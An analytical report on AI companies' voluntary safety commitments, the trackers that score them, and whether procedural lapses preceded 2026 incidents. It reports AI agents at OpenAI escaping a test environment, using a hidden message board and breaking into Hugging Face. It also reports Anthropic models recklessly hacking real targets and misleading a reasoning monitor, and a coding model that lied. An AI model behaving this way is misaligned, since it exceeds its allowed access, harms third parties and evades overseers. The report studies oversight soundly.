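Most of what the public knows about AI developers' lapses comes from outsiders who compare what a company promised with what it later published. No regulator visits AI developers four times a year, as MSHA does with underground coal mines.

### The promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed the following July. Among other things, they promised to have testers probe their models for dangers, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to publish reports on what their models can do and how they tested them.

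The first version of the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to a new model slightly less powerful than the best one available. For the second group of companies, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later, but by the end of 2025 only twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These frameworks cover risks such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

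California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice puts similar duties on companies that sign it. But Gallagher, who writes for the watchdog group the Midas Project, points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the companies still write the frameworks and judge their own compliance. Gallagher also describes how Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to satisfy the California law. If that account is right, Anthropic could break its more detailed voluntary policy without breaking the law.

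### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. They searched the 16 companies' own public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave each company a point for every indicator that its documents showed it had met.

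| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was about 53%. Small differences in this table, such as OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic, mean little because each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points and the scorers often disagreed. Two researchers scored the companies independently and gave different answers on 117 of the 480 items, or about seven per company, which they then settled by discussion.

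The scores also varied by topic. Companies did best on marking AI-generated images and audio, with an average of 92%, but many got those points only because they don't make such models. The average for the eight companies that do was 84%. On offering rewards to outsiders who find flaws, the average was 34%, and half the companies scored zero. Protecting model weights came last at 17%, with 11 companies on zero. (The study also gives this average as 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies imply 17%.)

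All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute examine their models.

Some of the commitments were too vague to score with much confidence. The companies promised to protect children, for example, without saying how. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against it. Meta therefore got the point for working with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. A stricter scorer could reasonably have withheld the point.

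### The Midas Project's trackers

The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original Seoul signatories in February 2025, when their frameworks were due. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

Missing a published deadline is a clear procedural lapse, but the grades also reflect how good the project thought each framework was, so a company could publish on time and still get a poor grade. The project criticized even the better frameworks for vague risk thresholds.

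The group also maintains Watchtower, a record of changes to AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. Each entry concerns a particular event, much like a citation from an inspector. The group asks companies for comment in at least some cases, so an entry can also include the company's response.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. The indicators cover safety tests, present-day harms, safety frameworks, plans for extreme risks, governance and openness. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, weighting the indicators as they thought right, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4 points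 and a C is worth 2.

The second column in the table comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the edition before.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- |
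| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F |

Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta improved less than its change in rank suggests. Only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in December, and Meta would have come fourth in July with an unchanged score because the scores of the companies just above it fell. OpenAI's grade dropped from a C+ to a C after its score fell by 0.03 points.

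xAI's score fell much more, but part of the drop may be because, for the first time, xAI did not return the institute's survey. Sixteen of the survey's 35 questions are about whistleblowing policies, which count toward the governance grade. xAI's governance grade fell from a D to an F, and its information-sharing grade fell from a C to a D. The institute had also added one new expert and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so the two editions aren't fully comparable.

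Mistral objected to its grade, telling Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their model weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). That may explain a low grade for built-in safeguards, but not why Mistral still had no full safety framework after signing the Seoul commitments.

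Axios also notes that several of the experts are prominent advocates of action against extreme AI risks. Such a panel may well grade more harshly than others would, though this would lower the companies' grades overall more than it would change their ranking. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the experts disagreed.

### A document that came late

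The lapses that these trackers and journalists have recorded fall into four kinds. The simplest is a document that is missing or late.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on April 9 that Google still had not published one. Google had promised the White House a report on every major release that advanced the state of the art, and had made similar promises in Seoul and under a G7 code of conduct.

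Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". It did not answer questions about whether the British or American government's AI institute had also tested the model. Google had published a technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models by August, when its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) referred readers to it.

If Google's reply is accurate, the tests took place and only the report was late, so this was a paperwork lapse. Outsiders could not check that in April without the report. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep such basic promises were clearly releasing models too quickly. This is the common-cause explanation, in which haste leads to both procedural lapses and safety failures. It's plausible, but a company rushing a launch can also test properly and put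 off only the report.

### A rule with two readings

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends more computing time on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework called for new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but Google published none with the release.

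The Midas Project asked why. According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had confirmed the release was safe through further evaluations. A week after the launch, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and described it in the announcement as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. Users had apparently had access to the new model for that week, while Google cited tests of the old one.

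According to the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's position was that the framework did not strictly require new tests but that it had run some anyway. The blogger found both the argument and the delay unacceptable. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought critics were missing the point. He argued that anyone willing to pay for enough computing could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered, so companies should test every model with a large computing budget from the start. This was a good argument about testing in general, but a weaker defence of Google once it emerged that Deep Think was running on a new model.

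Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes a full evaluation that concentrated on Deep Think. The model stayed below every level at which Google considers an ability critically dangerous, though it passed an early-warning threshold for hacking, as its predecessor had. The card gives results "as of February, 2026", so Google could have finished the tests before or after the launch on the 12th. If it finished them before, the lapse was a week's delay in publishing the results, but if it finished them after, it released a much stronger model before knowing whether it was dangerous. An overseer would want to treat these cases very differently, but the public record doesn't show which one happened.

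A jump from 31% to 85% seems clearly to be a material increase in performance, so the critics' reading of the rule is more natural than Google's. Google had also published a separate card for the previous generation of Deep Think. But no independent body settles such disputes, so anyone tracking these commitments has to choose a reading before recording a violation.

### A threshold set aside

Sometimes a company decides that a clear rule doesn't apply. For example, xAI's framework set a limit of 50% for lying on an honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied in 71.9% of cases, and said the limit was not meant for coding models.

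This kind of lapse is easier to establish when a commitment sets a numerical limit than when it depends on what counts as "material". A reviewer still has to judge whether the exception is reasonable, and it helps to know whether the company wrote it down before needing it.

### A rule changed before it could bind

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic released the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The previous version matched each level of dangerous ability with a set of safeguards and implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not put them in place in time. The new version drops this commitment to pause.

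The first of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

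Another of Anthropic's reasons was that governments had moved slowly, when it had hoped they would act as the dangers became clearer. It also thought that a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, since a report by the research organization RAND had found that protecting models from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have redefined the higher levels to make them easy to meet, but it said this would have gone against the spirit of the policy.

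In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, it would fall behind and less careful companies would take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that the old rules had also created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

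Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to report every three to six months on the risks from its models and to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to match a competitor's better safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, were critical of the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it would not keep. They were less worried than others about losing the commitment to pause, because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and because a footnote in the old policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. They still worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will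 use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

They also describe a complaint about trust, which is that many people had understood the pause as binding and Anthropic had not corrected them. This seems fair even if the new policy is better. A broad exception in a footnote makes a promise much weaker than its headline suggests, so readers have good reason to check the footnotes of the next policy.

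The Future of Life Institute's expert panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

Changing a rule is not strictly a procedural lapse, because Anthropic did not skip a step that its policy required at the time. A tracker that counts only violations would miss the change, just as an overseer counting missed steps at NASA would have missed the formal decisions to accept damaged O-rings. Watchtower records changes as well as violations.

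Giving up the commitment to pause also differs from missing an easy deadline. Pausing would have been one of the hardest promises for Anthropic to keep, so abandoning it is weak evidence of whether the company will keep easier ones. It is better evidence of what Anthropic would do in the situation that mattered most, when its safeguards were not ready and its competitors were still moving ahead.

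### Disclosure and safety

All of these trackers depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues used only this material, and they acknowledge that a company may keep a promise without showing it, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the company did nothing. The companies had not promised the White House that they would publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. Only Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting disloyal staff, for instance, but a company might sensibly keep such a programme secret.

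The Future of Life Institute also uses journalism, outside tests and its survey, but it cannot verify companies' official accounts and has to assume they are true. An inspector at the Upper Big Branch mine who trusted the official record book was in a similar position. The institute admits it can be hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one.

As a result, the scores measure openness more directly than safety. In July 2026, the three leading companies each got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for dealing with extreme risks (B+ and D+ for Anthropic). A company could raise its overall grade by publishing more about what it already does, without making any model safer. Openness still helps safety somewhat, because outsiders can criticize a test only if they know about it.

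The White House study and the index both placed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the top three. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both relied on many of the same kinds of company document, so both will overrate a company that writes well about safety but practises it badly.

Outsiders can count a company's violations only if it made commitments they can check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve frameworks, found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them. The median score was about 18%, and combining the best practices from all twelve would have raised it to only 54%.

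Suppose one company makes 40 checkable promises and breaks two (5%), while another makes four and breaks one (25%). The first has twice as many recorded lapses, although the second is five times as likely to break any given promise. A company with no framework, such as DeepSeek, has no framework rules to break, so it would have a perfect record in a count of broken rules. The index corrects for this by giving DeepSeek an F for having no framework.

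Dividing a company's lapses by the number of its checkable promises would help, much as the trucking score divides violations by inspections. But a company could dilute its record by making dozens of promises it was certain to keep. A more reliable comparison would take one duty that several companies share, such as publishing a system card on the day of release, and count how often each company met it.

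Even that comparison would be distorted if companies responded by promising less. Anthropic's new safety goals are more specific than much of what they replaced, but the company does not treat them as binding, so missing one no longer counts as breaking a commitment. If trackers record fewer violations at Anthropic over the next few years, the company may have become more reliable, or it may have made fewer binding commitments.

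## Whether lapses at AI developers came before serious failures

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during tests. Critics had already accused both companies of not following their own safety rules. The accusations are dated, so we can check which ones came before the failures and whether they concerned the same danger. These checks matter because it is easy to find a pattern in hindsight.

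### Anthropic

The October 2024 review in which Anthropic disclosed its three-day delay also found other lapses. Staff had lacked clear guidance on how and where to note changes to provisional tests. Some tests also omitted standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, that might have slightly improved its performance. This last lapse matters most for safety, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, partly because its tests still showed the model well short of the danger thresholds.

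Anthropic concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and make its rules more flexible. Better tracking could prevent lapses. More flexible rules would also reduce the number of recorded lapses, but perhaps only by allowing what the old rules prohibited.

The next dispute concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, and gave only to selected organizations. Anthropic's safety framework required it to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its risk assessment if the model was significantly more capable and deployed publicly, or if it was used internally and posed significant extra risks. For internal use, the deadline was 30 days after Anthropic determined that the model posed such risks. Anthropic published the discussion on April 7. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*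 argues that this was probably too late.

Staff began using Mythos on February 24, so the earliest possible deadline under the internal rule was March 25, 13 days before Anthropic published. But the 30 days began only when Anthropic made its determination, and the framework set no time limit for that. Anthropic had found the risk of the model acting against its developers' wishes "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not be a significant increase. The critic thought this half of the case was unclear.

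The critic found the other half stronger. Anthropic appeared to treat the April announcement as a public deployment, although only about 50 organizations had access. Some of them had already been using the model for several weeks. If giving 50 organizations access is a public deployment, it is hard to see why giving the first dozen access was not.

One commenter replied that a public deployment naturally means one that ordinary people can use, which Mythos was not. On that reading, Anthropic published the discussion before it had to. The commenter suggested that Anthropic had copied the passage implying otherwise from an earlier system card, or had written it when planning a general release. Another commenter was tired of such defences and complained that Anthropic repeatedly implies it will do something, then says it never technically promised to.

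The first commenter seems right about ordinary English. But on that reading, the framework had no rule for a model available to dozens of outside companies but not to the public, and a rule would have been useful there.

Publishing a finished assessment a few weeks late would be a paperwork lapse. The post also quotes a more worrying admission that Anthropic did not know how much risk Mythos posed when it first deployed the model internally. That concerns the assessment itself rather than its publication, and the framework did not clearly require Anthropic to finish an assessment before that deployment.

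The critic worried mainly that Anthropic might be unable to write a checklist and follow it, and cared little about the deadline or the framework. Some people hope that AI systems will soon do most safety research, with a few humans supervising. The critic expects those humans to be under at least as much time pressure as the staff who released Mythos, and to make much harder judgements than whether a release is public. The critic concludes from this that getting easy things right predicts getting hard things right, but offers no data.

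Redwood Research, an AI safety group, criticized a lapse more closely related to safety. In about 8% of Mythos's training episodes, an error exposed the model's reasoning to the automatic grader that scores its work. The same error had affected two earlier models. Advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of planned misbehavior. If the grader also receives the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and reveals less.

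It was at least the second accident of this kind. A separate error had exposed Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than one in 10,000 samples. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic seems not to have clearly decided whether to keep the reasoning hidden.

Redwood guesses that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a process for catching such errors in advance would have taken about two weeks of one person's work. It suggests reading 100 random samples of what the grader sees. At an error rate of 8%, the chance that all 100 would look fine is about 1 in 4,000 (0.92^100). The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the smaller error.

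This lapse weakened a safeguard, which makes it more serious than a late document. Redwood still did not think it was typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic had not made keeping the reasoning readable a top priority and seemed to try harder on the measures it relied on more. Redwood praised Anthropic for reporting the errors and OpenAI for apparently avoiding them. An overseer who ranked the two companies by this lapse alone would have put OpenAI ahead.

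On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It later found a fourth, from January. According to Anthropic, the same outside firm built all the tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake left the models connected to the real internet.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had apparently believed that their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that it had trusted the models' explanations too much. The models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both behaviours in earlier system cards, but its pre-release audits gave no warning of anything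 this severe. It has arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

None of the lapses that critics raised concerned how Anthropic or its partners set up these tests. The exposed reasoning is the most closely related lapse. Anthropic found that a new monitor for models' reasoning would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Training that rewards good-looking reasoning could plausibly make a model's reasoning more persuasive in this way. But that is speculation, and Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning.

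The order of events also weakens the case that the Mythos lapses were an early warning. When critics raised the lapses in April, the January incident had already happened, although nobody at Anthropic had noticed it. At most, the lapses could have been a reason to search for failures that had already occurred.

### OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's safety framework, which California law had just made binding, called for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards.

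OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts indicated this one could not. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led rankings for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the model. Gallagher points out that in the model's system card, OpenAI announced that it was activating the safeguards, then conceded much later that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

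Even if OpenAI read its rule correctly, its decision depended on whether the model had an ability that OpenAI could not measure well. A cautious company would have assumed that the model might have it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes taking this approach in other cases, treating models as having crossed a threshold when OpenAI could not rule it out.

In July 2026, AI agents running mostly on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. This counts as a serious failure because OpenAI had lost control of the agents, although it reported no effect on its customers' data.

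OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Sabin's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
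| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about related activity, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| July 5 | The security team responded to an outage that the agents had caused, but its leaders did not know about the message board, and tests later resumed |
| July 11 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| July 19 | A security alert led to an investigation |
| July 21 | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement |

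OpenAI acknowledges that it handled early warning signs poorly. It used monitors to read models' reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

It is unclear whether the staff who let the tests continue broke a rule. The May framework required employees to escalate possible safety incidents "as appropriate", which left much to their judgement. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate and who can stop a test. If the old rules were vague, an auditor might have found no procedural lapse in May or June.

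The early signs at OpenAI were much better warnings than a missing document, because agents were already doing on a small scale what they later did on a large one. The leaks at Texas City and the helicopter pilots' complaints in Iraq were warnings of the same kind. But outsiders didn't learn of the signs at OpenAI until August, when the company described them.

Critics raised another lapse after the incident. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, September 14, 2026) reported the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI had not published the risk ratings described in its May framework. The framework covers four dangers and sets out three tiers for three of them, including loss of control. The system cards for three releases from June to September did not include these tiers. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and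 that its older Preparedness Framework was still the basis for managing serious risks.

The framework commits OpenAI to less than the critics suggest. OpenAI promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and called most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It also said it would publish details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does rate the models under the older framework: high for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks, and below high for AI self-improvement. But self-improvement is only one of several routes to loss of control, so the critics can reasonably complain that OpenAI left out much of that danger.

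If OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control but did not publish the result, the lapse was in paperwork, whereas if it never made the assessment, it skipped a safety check. Even a published tier might not have helped, because the framework mainly covers models released to the public, and an internal model carried out most of the attack. But doing the assessment might have led someone to ask how well OpenAI could contain its agents.

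The tiers were missing in June, before the July attack, but the accusation came two months after the attack, when journalists and prosecutors were already examining OpenAI's conduct. Outcome selection may therefore have affected this accusation, but not the February complaint. In a third accusation, also made after the attack, critics told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached "critical", the highest cybersecurity risk level in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. In September, it gave that rating to a newer model, Astra.

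California sued OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and that the attack was "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. This is the common-cause explanation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran or how often other developers lost control.

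An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The two sides also seem to disagree about how OpenAI found out. The state says OpenAI learned it had lost control when Hugging Face told it about the attack, while OpenAI says its own alert led to the discovery and it then notified Hugging Face.

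No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's explanation includes training that sometimes rewarded models for cheating, tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and poor communication between teams. Haste might cause these problems and also lead a company to interpret its safety rules loosely. To establish that connection, the state would need internal records showing, for example, that the same pressure to release quickly led to both the February decision and the decision to keep testing in June.

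### xAI

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months after the deadline the company had set itself. A week later, xAI released the coding model that exceeded the framework's limit on lying.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorization and bypassed the company's review process. In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, which xAI blamed on a faulty software update. Around the start of 2026, Grok made sexualized images of real women and children at users' request, and regulators in several countries opened investigations.

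The first two failures were embarrassing and offensive but probably do not meet this report's definition of a serious failure. There is a stronger case for counting the images as major damage, because they harmed many real people.

The late framework had little to do with any of these failures. Such frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes such as biological attacks and loss of control, so having one earlier would probably not have stopped Grok from posting slurs or editing photographs to undress people. The limit on lying also addressed a different problem. The public record contains no direct evidence that the late framework and the failures shared a cause, though one could still argue that a company careless about its framework will be careless about its chatbot.

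If xAI's account is accurate, a procedural lapse contributed directly to Grok's failure in May 2025. Someone skipped a review of the chatbot's instructions, and it then misbehaved in front of millions of people. xAI promised better checks, but another faulty change got through two months later. The skipped review was therefore a more useful warning about Grok than a missing framework was, much as a missing record of work on a door plug was a more useful warning than an untidy file elsewhere in Boeing's factory.

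### The sequence

Critics also flagged lapses at Google, including the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing evaluations for Deep Think, but no comparable failure is known to have followed. In late August 2026, Sabin named Anthropic and Meta, but not Google or xAI, as the other companies that had reported their models hacking real systems in tests.

| Lapse | Later failure | Did anyone flag the lapse first? | Same hazard? | Is a shared cause documented? |
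|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: tests three days late, 2024 | Models accessed real systems during tests, 2026 | Yes, Anthropic did | Only loosely | No |
| Anthropic: Mythos discussion possibly late | Same | Not before the January incident | Partly, since it covered models acting against their developers' wishes | No |
| Anthropic: reasoning exposed to graders | Same | Not before the January incident | Partly, since it affects monitoring | No |
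| OpenAI: disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | Yes, five months before | Mostly, but for a different model | Alleged by California |
| OpenAI: risk tiers missing | Same | No, two months after | Yes, for loss of control | Alleged by California |
| OpenAI: early signs not acted on | Same | Only inside the company | Yes | Yes, OpenAI admits that its poor response contributed |
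| xAI: framework six months late | Grok's posts and images, 2025–2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Google: late report, missing evaluations | None known | Yes | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is the best example of a public warning that preceded a serious failure. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not protected against a skilled hacking model acting on its own, and within five months OpenAI's agents carried out an attack on their own. The match is imperfect because the complaint concerned a released product, while the attack came mostly from an unreleased research model.

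Of the three companies, only OpenAI had early signs with a documented causal link to a serious failure, and those signs were direct warnings. The evidence that lapses and failures shared a common cause is weaker at all three, perhaps partly because outsiders can see little of the companies' internal decisions.

### Easy things and hard things

The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI are a partial test of the claim that getting easy things right predicts getting hard things right. Something fairly easy went wrong in both cases. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, and checking a connection is much easier than working out a model's goals. At OpenAI, one team saw agents on the internet in May, but the leaders who responded to the July outage did not know about the message board that team had seen.

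These examples suggest a more modest version of the critic's argument. Some of the many easy steps in AI development are important safeguards, and a company that often misses easy steps will sooner or later miss an important one. This argument doesn't depend on easy and hard tasks requiring the same skill. It is also a reason for an overseer to worry more about an unchecked internet connection than about a late discussion of risk.

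There is less support for the stronger claim that carelessness about deadlines predicts poor judgement on hard questions. The people who decide whether a release is public are probably not the people who check how an outside firm has configured a test. Anthropic's record on hard tasks is also mixed. Its pre-release audits failed, but it did some difficult things reasonably well after its incidents. It extended its search from about 141,000 records of model activity to about 481 million, and it publicly withdrew its first, more comfortable explanation.

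Companies may also put less effort into steps they consider unimportant, as Redwood thought Anthropic had done with exposed reasoning. If so, mistakes in those steps reflect the companies' priorities more than their abilities. Redwood nevertheless expects such mistakes to become more common and more dangerous as AI systems do more of the development work, since people will have less time to check each step.

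A researcher could test the stronger claim by choosing a few easy duties that all developers share, recording which developers perform them on time, and later checking whether those developers' risk assessments turned out to be more accurate.

### Too few companies

If a failure means that a company's model broke into real systems during testing, then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each reported one, according to Sabin, while Google and xAI are not known to have. All five companies have lapses on record, including Meta, which the Midas Project found in 2025 had not fully kept its promise about a safety framework. Lapses therefore occurred at all three companies with a reported failure and at both companies without a reported one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.

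Lapses could still be useful as warnings, but "has any lapse on record" is too crude a test when every company meets it. The result would also change if we judged a few lapses differently. If we accepted Google's reading of its rule on Deep Think and dismissed its late report as trivial, half of the companies that had no failure would have a lapse on record, and the ratio would be 2. If we excused xAI as well, the ratio would be infinite.

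With only five companies, even a perfect match between lapses and failures would be weak evidence. If exactly three companies had lapses and the same three had failures, there would be a one in ten chance of that match occurring by luck, because there are ten ways to choose three companies from five.

Counting each company's lapses would use more of the information, but xAI arguably has the worst record on its framework and has had no known failure of this kind. Treating each model release as a separate case would produce more cases, but releases from one company share the same managers and habits, so 20 releases from OpenAI are not 20 independent tests. The Hugging Face attack also involved at least two models, and counting it once for each would be misleading.

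Serious failures were also more common among these five AI developers than in mines and shipping, where they are so rare that most warnings are false alarms. Three of the five reported a break-in within about two months, so a prediction of a break-in at every leading developer in 2026 would have been right at least 60% of the time. If lapses had a likelihood ratio of 3, finding one would raise the probability of a break-in from 60% to 82%. That would be useful, but the high base rate would already have given an overseer good reason to inspect all five.

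### Candour

Differences in openness can make lapses and failures appear related even if they are not. Suppose ten developers have each had one lapse and one failure, but four disclose everything and six disclose nothing. The public record would show four developers with both a lapse and a failure and six with neither. Lapses would appear to predict failures perfectly, although they had no predictive value.

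Something like this may have happened with Anthropic. It published the facts that Redwood used to criticize it, and it found its first three incidents by searching its own records. That search missed the fourth, which turned up only when staff were collecting material for METR. A developer that never searched for incidents could truthfully say it knew of none.

Grok's failures happened in public, so xAI could not have hidden them, but incidents inside a company's test environment may stay secret unless a victim notices. Any comparison of xAI's public failures with Anthropic's internal ones therefore partly reflects differences in the kind of product.

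OpenAI also published more detail about the attack than the law required, according to Platformer. But *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes how OpenAI limited the outside review. Three researchers from METR and Redwood had six days to study more than a thousand long records of agents' work, with help from one of the models involved in the incident. OpenAI chose the researchers and let them examine only the period from June 26 to July 13.

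The signs from late May fall outside that period, so the public relies on OpenAI's own account of the earliest and perhaps most important warning. The California Attorney General also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigation. A company can be open about one subject and guarded about another, so an overseer can't adjust for differences in candour by giving each company a single score.

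### Capability

Greater model capability can also make both lapses and failures more likely. A model that can't hack won't break into anyone's systems, however badly its developer configures the test. Rules for dangerous models apply only to developers that have such models. OpenAI faced a complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex because it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity, and a weaker model would not have triggered the rule. Developers at the frontier have more chances to break a safety rule and to suffer a serious failure, just as truck drivers who cover more miles have more chances to receive a violation and to crash.

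This is harder to judge because models improved quickly in 2026 and the break-ins came to light within weeks of each other, at companies with different records of keeping promises. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute also reported an incident during its testing of Claude Mythos 5. The institute has its own staff and procedures, so the incident suggests that the model's behaviour or the difficulty of testing it safely was at least partly responsible. This supports OpenAI's argument that the whole industry has the problem.

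A fair comparison would match developers whose models had similar abilities at the same time and faced similar tests. Perhaps three or four companies would qualify. It should also examine how each company responded to its first signs of trouble. The models' abilities can explain why OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face, but not why the tests continued after staff saw agents on the internet in May.

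## How overseers use minor lapses

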